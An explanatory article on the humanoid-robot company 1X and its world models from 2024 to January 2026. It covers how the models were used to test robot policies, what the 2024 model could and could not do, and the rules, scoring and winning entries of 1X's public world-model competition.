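# 1X's world models before January 2026, and how they led to the claim that NEO can learn tasks from video

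## What is a robot world model, and what were 1X's robots running?

1X, a maker of humanoid robots in Palo Alto, California, announced on 12 January 2026 that its home robot NEO could turn any request into a movement by first generating a video of the task. In the press release (1X, 2026), founder and chief executive Bernt Børnich said that NEO had gained this ability after "years of developing our World Model". A world model is a learned program that predicts how a scene will change, and 1X had been publishing work on them since June 2024. For most of that time, 1X used its world models to test the software that moved its robots, not to move the robots themselves. It is therefore unclear what the years of development involved, or how much of the earlier work went into the January 2026 system. 1X has also used the name "1X World Model" for three different systems, published in September 2024,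 June 2025 and January 2026.

### World models and policies

A robot's policy is the program that chooses its movements. It takes in camera images and joint positions, perhaps with an instruction such as "grab the mug", and outputs commands for the arms and hands. A world model takes in the same images and a proposed movement, and predicts what the camera will show next. If the robot is reaching for a mug and the proposed movement takes its hand too far to the left, the predicted video should show the hand missing the mug.

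Monas and Jang (2024), in *1X World Model*, defined the term in much this way, as a program that can imagine how the world evolves "in response to an agent's behavior". Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey of the field, write the two kinds of program as conditional probabilities, where the part after the bar is what the program receives. Put into words, their formulas are:

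World model: p(future states | current state, movements, instruction)

Policy: p(next movements | current observation, instruction)

The "state" can be any description of the scene. In 1X's systems it is video from the robot's own camera. Hou and colleagues also require that a world model's predictions change with the robot's actions in a way that helps to decide what to do, so generating plausible video is not enough. They count written instructions as actions, as well as motor commands.

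The broader definition matters for 1X because its 2025 and 2026 models take different inputs. The 2025 model was action-conditioned, meaning that it received exact robot movements and predicted their result. 1X (2025) showed it generating four futures from one starting image, in which NEO grabbed a mug, wiped the countertop, stepped backwards or played an imaginary guitar, depending on the movements supplied. The January 2026 model is text-conditioned, meaning that it receives a written instruction and generates a video of the robot carrying it out. Someone who uses the narrower and more usual definition, in which a world model predicts the next state from the current state and a physical action, could reasonably call the 2026 model a video generator with a controller attached.

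Three more terms come up often. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely, for instance by moving their hands while wearing a virtual-reality headset, and the recording can serve as a training example of how to reach for the mug. A rollout is one attempt at the task, from the first frame to success or failure, and either a robot or a world model can produce one. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. Engineers save many checkpoints and then have to find out which one is best at picking up mugs. According to the technical report that 1X published with the 2025 model, one round of training can produce dozens of candidates, and a statistically sound test of each one takes hundreds to thousands of attempts.

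### Two ways of generating video

One method predicts the next image in a video much as a language model predicts the next word. An encoder turns each image into a grid of tokens, each an entry in a fixed list, and a decoder turns the grid back into an image. In the data 1X released in 2024, according to the documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *1xgpt*, an image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 16 tokens, or 256 numbers, and the list has 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, entries. A network learns to predict the next image's tokens from those of the previous images. It assigns probabilities to the possible entries at each position, the program uses these to pick an entry for each, and the decoder turns the resulting grid into an image. To generate a longer video, the program adds the new image to the history and repeats the procedure, so a mistake in one image becomes part of the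 input for the next.

The other method is diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to real video and the network learns to remove it. To generate a new video, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until frames appear. A starting image, an instruction or a series of movements can steer the process at every step. Different starting noise gives a different video, even with the same instruction and starting image. Many systems use latent diffusion, which runs this process on a compressed version of the frames and then decodes the result into pixels.

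Both methods work on footage from 1X's robots. When 1X opened the second stage of a public prediction contest, *1X World Model* (Ho and Monas, 2024) invited entrants to use diffusion models as an alternative to predicting tokens. Mereu, Scannell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative World Modelling for Humanoids*, entered one system of each type. They adapted an existing video generation model to predict frames and used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict tokens. 1X's public baseline models of 2024 predicted tokens, but its January 2026 model is a diffusion model, according to the technical post published with the press release (1X, 2026).

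### Three jobs for a world model

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 world models, distinguishes three uses for them in robotics: testing policies, producing training data and planning actions. The distinction is useful here because 1X changed what it used its models for between 2024 and 2026.

A world model can replace a real kitchen when testing a robot's policy. The policy receives an image and proposes a movement, the world model generates the frames that would follow, and the policy responds to those frames. A person or another program then judges whether the robot has completed the task, such as picking up a mug. Shang and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, as the judge. They then check whether success rates in the world model rise and fall with those in a conventional simulator. Testing requires an action-conditioned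 model because the generated video must show the result of the policy's own movements, including clumsy ones. A model that showed a successful grab after a clumsy movement would hide the policy's failure.

The second job is to supply practice or training data. A policy can practise inside the generated video and learn from its successes and failures there. Alternatively, the world model can generate videos of the task, and a second program can work out the movements in them. The videos and their matching movements can then be added to the policy's training set. Shang and colleagues measure how useful this synthetic data is by training a policy with varying amounts of it and recording how much the policy improves. If the mug drifts into the hand in a generated video, the policy may learn a grasp that fails on a real counter.

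A world model can also choose the movements itself. It receives the instruction and the current image and generates a video of the robot picking up the mug. An inverse dynamics model (IDM), which infers the movement that led from one frame to another, converts the video into commands, and the robot executes them. Together, the world model and the IDM serve as a policy. *WorldArena* evaluates this use by the share of tasks that the commands complete in a simulator.

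*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) divides the uses a little differently. It groups evaluation with planning and adds representation learning, in which a network learns to predict the future mainly to improve its internal description of the scene. For 1X, separating evaluation from planning is more useful because they need different data. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a model can learn passive prediction from video alone, but a simulator or evaluator also needs recorded actions and outcome labels. A model that tests mug-grabbing policies therefore needs robot data, including failed grabs. A model that turns sentences into video can learn a great deal from ordinary footage of people, and the IDM does much of the linking between images and movements.

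A model that makes convincing videos may still do any of these jobs poorly. Shang and colleagues found that models with high visual quality did not necessarily perform well on robot tasks.

Monas and Jang presented their 2024 model as a tool for the first job and said they hoped to train policies inside a learned simulator later. The 2025 model did the first job too. 1X ended that announcement by saying it expected synthetic robot data to be indistinguishable from real data soon, so the second job was still in the future. In January 2026 the company moved on to the third job.

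### The company and its robots

1X began in Norway as Halodi Robotics. eeNews Europe's *OpenAI backs Norwegian bipedal robot startup in $23m round* dates its founding to 2014, while 1X's slides from a 2025 computer vision conference give 2015. Eric Jang, later its vice president of AI, joined in 2022 as the only employee in California; he recalls about 40 colleagues in Norway and two in Texas. By March 2023, when OpenAI's Startup Fund led a $23.5 million investment in the company, it had taken its present name and had a wheeled humanoid, EVE, on the market (1X, 2023). It planned to spend part of the money on NEO, which would walk on two legs.

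EVE is 6 feet 2 inches (188 cm) tall and weighs 192 pounds (87 kg). According to 1X's *EVE* page, one person can control a fleet of them remotely. 1X deployed EVE for patrols in 2023. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that the company began to focus only on the home market in August 2024. The NEO that went on sale in October 2025 weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and followed two earlier versions, NEO Beta and NEO Gamma. The 2025 slides put the workforce at about 300, of whom 34 worked on AI. Those 34 built policies as well as world models, and the technical report on the 2025 world model lists four contributors.

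### What moved the robots before 2026

EVE learned by imitation. Operators steered the robots through a task, and a neural network learned to produce similar movements from similar images, which did not require predicting future video. In an undated post, 1X described a single network that sent commands to EVE's wheels, torso, head, arms and grippers ten times a second. The company first trained a base model on demonstrations from 30 EVE robots. It then trained copies further on a family of skills, such as handling doors, and finally on a specific task, such as opening one door. 1X said that a new skill took only a few minutes of data collection and training on a desktop graphics processor, and that the operators who recorded the demonstrations also trained the models.

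Redwood, which 1X announced on 10 June 2025, was a more general policy from the same line of work. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) gives its size as 160 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. This is small enough to run on NEO's own processor at about five cycles a second, so it can work in a home with a poor internet connection. Redwood combines the instruction, the camera image and a sequence of joint positions and forces into one internal description. A diffusion process then uses that description to generate movements for either EVE or NEO. Unlike the video diffusion described above, this process turns noise into motor commands.

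1X trained Redwood on teleoperated and autonomous episodes from both robots, including some collected with NEOs in its offices and employees' homes. Redwood also learned to estimate where NEO's hands and the relevant objects were in the image. 1X used only successful attempts to train the movements but used failed ones as well to train the estimates, so it could learn from the failures without teaching the robot to copy its mistakes. Redwood was a policy and not a world model, because it made these estimates for the present image and didn't predict future ones. However, 1X used its 2025 world model to test Redwood policies.

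1X reported that Redwood could fetch objects, open doors and move around a home. It could pick up objects that were not in its training data, in places that were also new to it, and choose whether to use the left hand, the right hand or both. Redwood controlled NEO's walking and posture as well as its arms, so NEO could lean into a heavy door or brace a hand against a wall while pulling one open. 1X published no success rates with the announcement, so the reliability of these demonstrated abilities is unknown. The next day, 1X presented a separate controller for walking, sitting, kneeling and climbing stairs, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward).

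People still did much of the work by operating NEO remotely. Oitzman (2025) noted in *1X's NEO humanoid gains autonomy with new Redwood AI model* that NEO had performed almost continuously at a trade show held by the chipmaker NVIDIA earlier that year, but under teleoperation. NEO went on sale on 28 October 2025 for $20,000 or $499 a month. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that it would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. Owners could book a "1X Expert" to guide NEO through any chore it did not know.

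In practice, the expert was an employee in a virtual-reality headset who saw through the robot's cameras and moved its body. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reported that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tested it. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reported the same, and said the robot's network still needed help to learn tasks such as loading a dishwasher and fetching a bottle of water from the fridge. Børnich told the newspaper that NEO would do most household tasks autonomously once deliveries began in 2026, though the quality would vary at first and improve as data came in. The operators were part of that plan because each session finished a chore and recorded an example for training. Eleven weeks after the launch, 1X announced that NEO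 could attempt tasks for which it had no examples.

The table gives the releases in order. The four AI updates from June 2025 onwards follow the dated list in 1X's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

| Date | Release | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2024 | World Model Challenge, with over 100 hours of EVE data | Lets outsiders build models that predict EVE's view | Ecosyste.ms |
| 8 July 2024 | Version 1.0 of the challenge data | Adds the robot's raw actions and a more efficient image encoder | Ecosyste.ms |
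| 17 September 2024 | The 2024 model | Simulates EVE in order to test policies | Monas and Jang |
| 5 November 2024 | Second stage of the challenge, with 100 hours of raw video | Invites outsiders to generate realistic future frames | Ho and Monas |
| 10 June 2025 | Redwood | Moves EVE and NEO | 1X |
| 11 June 2025 | Mobility controller | Makes NEO walk, sit, kneel and climb stairs | 1X |
| 16 June 2025 | The 2025 model | Predicts whether a policy's attempt will succeed | 1X |
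| 28 October 2025 | NEO, open for orders | Home robot, with remote experts for unfamiliar chores | Jang and colleagues |
| 12 January 2026 | The January 2026 model | Generates a video from an instruction, which an IDM turns into NEO's movements | 1X |

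## Why did 1X build a world model, and what could the 2024 version do?

1X built the 2024 model because it had trouble telling whether a new policy was better than the old one. Monas and Jang, who introduced the model on 17 September 2024, gave the example of a robot trained on 1,000 tasks. A new version may fold laundry better but open doors worse, so engineers would have to test the robot on all 1,000 tasks again to be sure that it had improved overall. 1X wanted to replace most of those tests with predicted video.

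### Testing a robot while its surroundings change

Three years earlier, while at Google, Jang had worked out how many attempts such testing requires. If a robot succeeds in a fraction P of N independent attempts, the standard error of the measured success rate is √(P(1 − P)/N). Jang (2021), in *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized*, gave the example of 5,000 attempts with a 50% success rate, for which the standard error is 0.7 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 points either way. A laboratory that improves its robot by a point at a time therefore needs thousands of attempts for each new version, and a person usually has to put the objects back after every attempt. Testing only a few tasks takes less work but can mislead. In another of Jang's examples, engineers who test a cooking robot only on banana bread will not notice if it gets worse at stir-fry as its banana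 bread improves.

Most laboratories make far fewer attempts. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), tests of robot manipulation often stop at 10 to 60 trials, and researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), a study of four policies on a small robot arm, ten attempts per condition gave the experimenters only about a 12% chance of detecting a fall in a policy's success rate from 70% to 40%. At two minutes per attempt, one robot would need two weeks of non-stop work to try each of 1,000 tasks ten times, and the engineers would still miss most declines of that size on individual tasks.

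The surroundings also change during the tests. Monas and Jang wrote that subtle differences in the background or lighting can make a policy much worse within days, even though its parameters stay the same. For example, a policy that 1X had trained to fold T-shirts deteriorated over 50 days. They did not say how much of the decline came from the lighting, the rest of the room or wear on the robot. Whatever the cause, 1X could not fairly compare a result from the first day with one from the fiftieth, and it could not repeat the first test because the room had changed.

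Keeping the room equally bright may not be enough. In the robot-arm study, the light drifted even within a session. Images taken at the same measured brightness as the training recordings differed from them in colour more than images taken in much dimmer light did.

### Why 1X wanted scaling laws

Monas and Jang also made a financial argument for better tests. They argued that robotics would need its own scaling laws before it could have its "ChatGPT moment", and that nobody could establish those laws without careful measurement. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's performance and the amount of data, computing power or parameters that went into it. Language model developers use such laws to estimate how well a larger model will perform before they pay to train it.

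A changing environment can hide a scaling law. Jang gave an example in a talk in June 2024, according to *1X*, an attendee's notes on the website Zenn. Engineers collect data on Sunday, test a policy with 100 million parameters on Monday and test one with 1 billion parameters on Friday. The larger policy does worse "because it's Friday". Jang also thought that scaling laws would be visible only across millions of tasks, far more than anyone could test with real robots.

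The same notes give other possible reasons, besides drift, why larger robot models sometimes disappointed. Their network designs may have been poorly chosen, or they may have seen too little data from the setting in which researchers tested them. In slides from 2025, 1X cited a comparison between Octo, a policy with 93 million parameters, and one with 55 billion as a sign that more parameters do not always help. Better tests would show whether a larger model had improved but would not by themselves fix a bad design.

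Jang has since become more optimistic about studying scaling without a learned simulator. In September 2026, after leaving 1X, Jang wrote in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* that researchers could now study scaling laws for robot imitation fairly reproducibly. They can do this without robots, by measuring how well models predict the actions in large collections of recordings not used in training. This only partly weakens the 2024 argument, because a policy can predict recorded movements closely and still close its gripper slightly too early and drop a mug. *GigaWorld-1*, published in July 2026, still called evaluation the main bottleneck for robot policies.

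### Why not use a physics simulator?

Roboticists could already test policies without a robot by using a physics simulator. Engineers specify the shape, weight and friction of each object, and the program calculates how the objects move. Monas and Jang named four simulators (Bullet, MuJoCo, Isaac Sim and Drake) and acknowledged that their main advantage is that an engineer can reset the scene exactly and run two policies under the same conditions. This would remove the Friday problem.

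They objected that people have to build the scenes by hand and that most simulators are designed for rigid objects, while homes are full of things that bend, tear or stick. They gave the examples of opening a cardboard box of coffee filters, cutting fruit and unscrewing a frozen jar of preserves. People are even harder to simulate. As a result, they said, simulated rooms tend to look sterile and lack the variety of real homes. Jang had made a similar complaint in 2021 about simulating a Rubik's cube. A researcher can buy a real one and put it in front of the robot, but making a simulated one turn correctly could take weeks.

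Even a carefully built simulated scene may behave differently from the real one. Roboticists call this the "sim2real gap". Jang gave VentureBeat the example of a door model downloaded from the internet, whose handle is unlikely to have the same spring stiffness as the one the robot will use. A policy could learn to press the simulated handle just hard enough and then fail to open the real door.

1X instead learned the simulator from recordings. If the robot has opened the office door many times, a network can learn from the video how the handle and door respond, without anyone having to measure the spring.

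Physics simulators were still more useful for testing than this criticism suggests. Four months before 1X's post, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that a simulator can rank policies well without copying a room exactly. They adjusted the stiffness and damping of a simulated arm so that the same commands moved it along nearly the same path as the real one. They also put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. Over about 1,500 evaluation episodes, the policies' performance in simulation correlated strongly with their performance on real robots. But they built these scenes for two standard robot setups, and a home robot would need many more, so their result answers the objection about accuracy better than the one about variety.

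Google DeepMind later produced good evidence for learned simulators. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) repeats the objections about hand-built objects, soft materials and unrealistic images. The team adapted DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would see as the arms moved. It then tested eight policies inside the model and compared the results with more than 1,600 real attempts. The model ranked the policies accurately on familiar kinds of scene, but its predicted success rates were too low. These results support 1X's general idea, though they came 15 months after its post and from a different model.

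Jang told VentureBeat that the model could develop its own gap from reality if its training data became stale, and that new recordings would fix this without anyone retuning the physics by hand. Updating the model also changes the test, however, so 1X has to rerun older policies before comparing scores. If 1X leaves the model unchanged, it can test policies at different times under identical conditions, but those conditions reflect the building as it was when the robots recorded it.

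### What the 2024 model could do

1X trained the model on thousands of hours of recordings it had collected over the previous year from EVE robots handling objects, moving around and interacting with people. Monas and Jang described the settings as homes and offices, but Jang told VentureBeat that 1X had collected all the data at its own offices. The difference matters because a model trained on data from only a few buildings may predict poorly in an unfamiliar kitchen.

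The recordings paired video with the robot's actions. In 1X's public data, these actions included joint angles, wheel speeds and the opening and closing of the grippers. The model received past frames and a series of actions and generated the frames that should follow. Monas and Jang did not give its size or design. However, the baseline models that 1X released for a competition announced in the same post learned from video without actions, according to Ecosyste.ms.

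The published clips show several abilities:

- **Following different actions.** From the same opening frames, the model generated different futures depending on the actions it received. In one EVE went to a door on the left, in another to a door on the right, and in a third it played an imaginary guitar.
- **Grasping boxes.** 1X gave the model one set of opening frames and three sets of actions for picking up boxes. In each video the grasped boxes rose and moved with the gripper, and the others stayed where they were.
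- **Moving soft and hinged objects.** The model generated videos of curtains, laundry, doors, drawers and chairs.
- **Folding a T-shirt.** One longer video showed a complete fold, which would be difficult to reproduce in a simulator designed for rigid objects.

The box clips are the most relevant to testing. A policy that reaches for the wrong box should fail the test, so the model has to move the box the gripper holds and leave the others in place. The three clips show it could do this at least some of the time. Monas and Jang said the examples of different actions did not come from the training data, so the model was not just replaying recordings. They did not say whether the rooms or objects were also new to the model.

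The model could also generate plausible video without receiving any actions. In these clips, EVE avoided people and obstacles while driving, presumably because the robots in the recordings usually did so. But if a policy being tested steers EVE towards a person, the video should show EVE getting dangerously close. 1X published no example of this.

### What the model got wrong

Monas and Jang published the model's failures as well as its successes. In its videos, objects sometimes changed shape or colour while the robot handled them, and sometimes disappeared. Objects that were partly hidden or at an awkward angle could become distorted as the video went on.

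The model also simulated gravity inconsistently. In one clip, a spoon fell to the table when the gripper released it, which Monas and Jang called an "emergent understanding" of physical properties. In another, a plate stayed suspended in the air.

Such errors could reverse the result of a test. If a policy lets go of a plate before reaching the table, but the world model shows the plate hanging in the air until the hand returns to it, the policy may appear to succeed. A sound policy may appear to fail if a mug disappears during a good grasp. These errors would do less harm if they affected every policy equally, but a policy that often drops plates would benefit more from a model that leaves them in the air than a policy that rarely drops them.

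1X also placed EVE in front of a mirror to see whether the reflection in the generated video would copy the robot's movements, but it did not. This error matters less for most chores than a floating plate, but it is another case where the model failed to connect the robot's actions with what its camera should see.

The post does not show how common these failures were. Monas and Jang published selected clips, gave no success rates or error measures for the model, and did not say how many videos they had generated to get those clips. The Decoder's *1X Technologies uses world models to optimize robot training* described the clips under a heading that said robots could fold T-shirts "most of the time", but the post gives no figure to support this for either the real robot or the model.

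1X also did not report the test needed to support its argument, which was to run several policies in the model and on EVE and check whether the same ones performed best in both. It could also have given the model images from different days and checked whether the T-shirt policy's predicted folds got worse as the real ones had. Monas and Jang described predicting real performance as a "holy grail" still to be reached. The clips show that a network could learn to generate responses to EVE's actions, including with cloth and doors, but not that 1X could rely on those responses to choose a policy.

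### From testing policies to training them

Monas and Jang end the post by saying they hope to train policies inside the learned simulator. Once the model could score a policy's attempt to fold a shirt, a training program could use the score to make the policy more likely to repeat the movements that led to success.

The model would need to be more accurate for training policies than for testing them. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on robot navigation in which policies trained in a simulator could exploit its imperfections. A policy trained in the 2024 model might likewise learn to leave a plate in mid-air.

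Jang had another reason for his interest in video prediction. Six months before the post, Jang (2024), in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)*, argued that developers should train their largest model to predict all of their data, because they would be able to afford to train it only once and could not know in advance everything they would need it for. He thought a model that had learned only to predict a robot's actions might be a poor starting point for other work. In his June 2024 talk, he listed as an open question whether predicting future images wasted parameters for a company that ultimately cared about actions. In January 2026, Jang (2026), in *leaving 1x*, described video models as the technology that 1X had bet on, because what they learn is similar to what a robot needs to learn. That same month, 1X used a world model to choose NEO's movements directly, a use the 2024 post had not mentioned.

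## What did 1X's open competition show about predicting a robot's view?

Three months before it published the 2024 model, 1X asked outsiders to build world models of EVE. Jang announced the 1X World Model Challenge in a talk at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Microsoft's *Embodied AI Workshop at CVPR 2024* (2024) lists the talk for 18 June. According to *1X*, the attendee's notes on the talk, 1X chose a public contest over an academic benchmark because Jang thought far more people were qualified to help than worked in academic research.

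1X released over 100 hours of recordings of EVE driving, tidying and handling laundry, and planned a competition in three stages. Entrants would predict the robot's next image as a set of probabilities in the compression stage and generate the image itself in the sampling stage. In the evaluation stage, they would use a world model to rank several policies without running them on a robot. The contest's documentation, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, calls evaluation the ultimate goal. 1X held the compression and sampling stages but does not appear to have launched the evaluation stage.

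### Predicting the next image as probabilities

From July 2024, each example in the compression stage was eight seconds of images from EVE's camera, taken twice a second. The entrant's model had to predict the 256 tokens of the next image from the tokens of the earlier images.

Each token could take any of 2<sup>18</sup> (262,144) values, so a full prediction for an image's 256 tokens would need about 67 million probabilities. To save memory, 1X split every token into two parts with 2<sup>9</sup> (512) possible values each, which reduced the total to about 262,000 probabilities. Models then had to predict the two parts independently, even where knowing one would have helped predict the other. 1X accepted that models without this restriction should score better, but it imposed the restriction on everyone.

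The score was the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to what actually happened. If the model gives the correct first part of a token the probability p₁ and the correct second part p₂, then:

Loss for one token = −ln p₁ − ln p₂

1X averaged the loss over all the tokens. A model that guesses blindly gives each of a token's two parts a probability of 1/512, so its loss is 2 ln 512, or about 12.5. 1X's better baseline model, with 138 million parameters, scored 8.79. The company offered $10,000 to the first entrant to reach a loss of 8.0 on a private test set.

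The baseline model's loss of 8.79 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 6,600, compared with 1 in 262,144 for random guessing. To reach the prize mark of 8.0, an entrant had to raise this probability to about 1 in 3,000. The stage is called "compression" because a program can use such predictions to store video in less space. Each token would take 18 bits with random guessing, about 12.7 with the baseline and about 11.5 with a model that reached the prize mark.

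The baseline's best guess was exactly right for only 3.2% of tokens. This figure probably understates how good its predictions were, because with so many possible values, several tokens may stand for nearly the same patch of image. Some of the future is also impossible to predict, as Jang acknowledged in the talk, so no model could reach a loss of zero. 1X did not estimate the lowest possible loss.

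The smaller baseline, with 35 million parameters, had a loss of 8.99. Roughly quadrupling the network's size lowered the loss by only 0.20, and winning the prize required a further drop of 0.79. Two models are too few to establish a trend. Both baselines also ignored the robot's actions, so including them was an obvious improvement to try.

However, the rules limited how much actions could help. Entrants could use the actions that led up to the last image they received, but not the ones that followed. If EVE stood between two doors, the model had to divide its probability between them, because it was not given the operator's next movements. A low loss therefore depended partly on predicting what the operator would do. A model used to test policies doesn't need to predict this, because the policy supplies the movements. It needs to predict their results, such as what happens after EVE turns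 left.

1X also banned entrants from finding the training clip most similar to the test clip and copying the frame that came next. It warned in the documentation that this would score reasonably well on the public validation set, which entrants used to check their own work, because the training data contained similar sequences. The private test set penalised such copying. The warning suggests that the 100 hours recorded at 1X's offices were fairly repetitive, and that a good validation score was weak evidence of how well a model would do in an unfamiliar room.

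### Did anyone win the $10,000?

1X does not appear to have announced a winner. The prize was still open on 5 November 2024, when Ho and Monas announced the sampling stage. In March 2025, 1X moved the contest to a new kind of token but kept the old offer open for six months from 1 March. The contest's public code page lists scores only for 1X's two baselines, but 1X stopped updating it well before the offer expired.

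Several teams later reported compression losses below 8.0 in the 2025 contest. That contest used different tokens and a different measure, so these losses don't count as winning scores in the earlier contest.

### New data, new rules

Alongside the sampling stage, 1X released 100 hours of raw video, so entrants no longer had to work with its compressed images. It also announced a partnership with NVIDIA and re-encoded the recordings with NVIDIA's new Cosmos tokenizer. The old encoder handled each image separately. Cosmos turns 17 consecutive frames into three grids of 32 by 32 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 64,000. The first grid covers the first frame, and the other two cover the next eight frames each.

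NVIDIA built the tokenizer to process frames in order, so the tokens for the start of a clip contain no information about the end. *1X world model challenge*, dhruvmsheth's account of one person's attempt at the contest, explains that this made it safe to give a model the first nine frames of a clip and ask it to predict the other eight without revealing any of the answer.

1X changed the tasks again in March 2025, when it joined OpenDriveLab, an organiser of robotics and autonomous driving contests, to hold rounds at two computer vision conferences, CVPR in June and ICCV in October. *Update app.py*, an edit to the contest's web page by a user called jmonas, describes the changes. In the sampling stage, entrants originally had to predict a frame half a second ahead. 1X extended this to two seconds to emphasise control by actions, and entrants could use the robot's future movements in their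 predictions.

Extending the prediction from half a second to two seconds and supplying the robot's future movements brought the contest closer to policy testing. EVE's view may hardly change in half a second, so a model could do well by repeating the last frame, but in two seconds an arm can cross the image and pick something up. Given the future movements, the model also no longer had to guess which door the operator would choose.

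In the new sampling task, a model received 17 frames, or just over half a second of video, and had to generate the 77th. It also received 25 numbers for each of the 77 frames. 1X's description of the data lists them as 21 joint angles, the state of each hand (open or closed), and the robot's forward and turning speeds. If these are the positions EVE actually reached, they may reveal part of the answer. For example, an arm that stops short in the recording may have been blocked by a stuck door. A policy being tested provides only commands, so the world model would have to predict that the arm will stop.

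Because of these changes, scores can be compared only within one version of the contest. The first data release, in June 2024, had only 1,000 possible tokens. Guessing among them at random would give a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which beats the 8.0 that later carried a prize. 1X marked its baseline for that release as incompatible with all later data.

| Contest version | What the model predicts | Extra information supplied | Measure | Score to note |
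|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, from July 2024 | Next image, as 256 tokens | Past actions | Sum of two cross-entropies | 8.79 (1X's baseline, public validation data) |
| Compression, from March 2025 | Next 17 frames, as 3,072 tokens | Past and future robot states | Top-500 cross-entropy | 6.64 (Revontuli, test data) |
| Sampling, November 2024 | A frame half a second ahead | Past robot states | PSNR | 26.5 (1X's mark for a competitive entry) |
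| Sampling, from March 2025 | A frame two seconds ahead | Past and future robot states | PSNR | 23.00 (Revontuli, test data) |

Top-500 cross-entropy uses only the 500 tokens to which a model assigns the highest probability at each position, which changes the loss considerably. Duke University's compression model had a loss of about 5.6 in the team's own tests with all tokens, and 7.50 on the leaderboard with the top 500.

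### What a PSNR of 23 means

The sampling stage used peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a predicted image with the real one pixel by pixel. The program takes the difference in brightness at each pixel, squares it, and averages the squares to get the mean squared error (MSE). For images with pixel values from 0 to 255:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher score is better, and a gain of 3 decibels (dB) means the squared error has halved. The winning score of 23.0 dB corresponds to an MSE of about 326. Its square root is about 18, so the predicted pixels were typically off by about 18 steps out of 255. By the same calculation, 1X's mark of 26.5 dB for the half-second task allowed a typical error of about 12 steps.

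An average over the whole image gives little weight to small objects, but household tasks often depend on them. Suppose a model predicts a frame perfectly except that a mug is missing. The mug covers 1% of the image, and its pixels differ from the counter behind it by 60 steps. The MSE is 0.01 × 60², or 36, and the PSNR is 32.6 dB. That is almost 10 dB better than the winning entry, even though the prediction is useless for deciding whether the robot picked up the mug.

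The entrants' models lost objects in this way. *Effective World Modeling for Humanoid Robots*, by Liu, Chu and Chen, reports disappearing objects as a common failure of the Duke model, especially objects the robot was not handling. Slides by Mereu, Scannell and colleagues, titled *Generative World Modelling for Humanoid Robots*, show objects losing their shape and colours drifting in the system that later beat Duke's. 1X had reported the same faults in its own 2024 model.

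### Duke's entry and Revontuli's

Duke won the CVPR round in June 2025, with 21.56 dB in sampling and 7.50 in compression. The next-best sampling entry scored 18.51 dB. For sampling, Duke used a diffusion model with 466 million parameters. The model had been trained on RealEstate10K, a collection of videos of house interiors, before Duke trained it on EVE's recordings for about a month.

Revontuli, a team from two companies and universities in Finland and Britain, won the ICCV round in October with scores of 23.00 dB and 6.64. OpenDriveLab also gave it the innovation award, which a committee decided based on the teams' technical reports. The champion's prize was $3,000 in each round, and the innovation award was another $5,000.

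For sampling, Mereu and colleagues adapted Wan 2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters that normally starts from an image and a written description. They made the following changes:

1. **Several starting frames.** Wan keeps its starting image fixed while it removes noise from the rest of the video. The team fixed several past frames instead, so that the model could see how things were already moving.
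2. **No text.** 1X's recordings had no written descriptions, so the team left the text input blank. They kept that part of the network in case someone wanted to use it later.
3. **Robot movements.** A small added network converted the 25 robot values into adjustments to Wan's internal calculations. Each group of frames received the adjustments for its own moment, so a movement of the arm affected the right part of the video.
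4. **Limited retraining.** The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a much smaller set of additions.

Revontuli trained its model in 36 hours, while Duke, the runner-up, took about a month. Revontuli reached this speed by training on several machines at once, using a cluster of 32 NVIDIA B200 processors. Duke used eight A5000s, which are much less powerful workstation cards. Revontuli trained for 23,000 steps with 1,024 clips in each, or about 24 million clips in total. Duke trained for 1.16 million steps with one clip per processor, or about 9 million. Revontuli's model processed more robot video in less time, but on much more powerful hardware, so the comparison does not show whether starting from Wan saved any time.

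A pretrained model was not enough by itself, either. When dhruvmsheth ran one of NVIDIA's Cosmos world models on the compression task without further training, the results were poor. The model was trained on video encoded with a different version of the tokenizer than the competition data. The images improved when dhruvmsheth encoded the raw video with the model's version.

Revontuli's compression entry was a transformer that the team trained from scratch in 17 hours. It has 136 million parameters, about as many as 1X's larger baseline. Like that baseline, it alternates between relating the tokens within a grid to each other and relating each position to the same position at earlier times. The team estimated that this needs about a fifth of the memory of relating every token to every other.

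The compression model predicted three grids in turn and used each prediction as input for the next. In training, it had always received the correct earlier grids, and its loss was higher when it had to use its own predictions instead. The team tried mixing the model's predictions into its training, but this made no meaningful difference. The problem would be more serious in policy testing, because neither task required predicting more than two seconds ahead, and folding a T-shirt takes far longer.

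Both sampling models also did worse on the test data than on the validation data. Duke's score fell from about 25.3 dB to 21.6, and the score for single predictions from Revontuli's model fell from 22.6 to 21.1. Neither team explained the drop. If the training and validation recordings resembled each other as closely as they had in the 2024 data, the validation scores probably overstated the models' accuracy.

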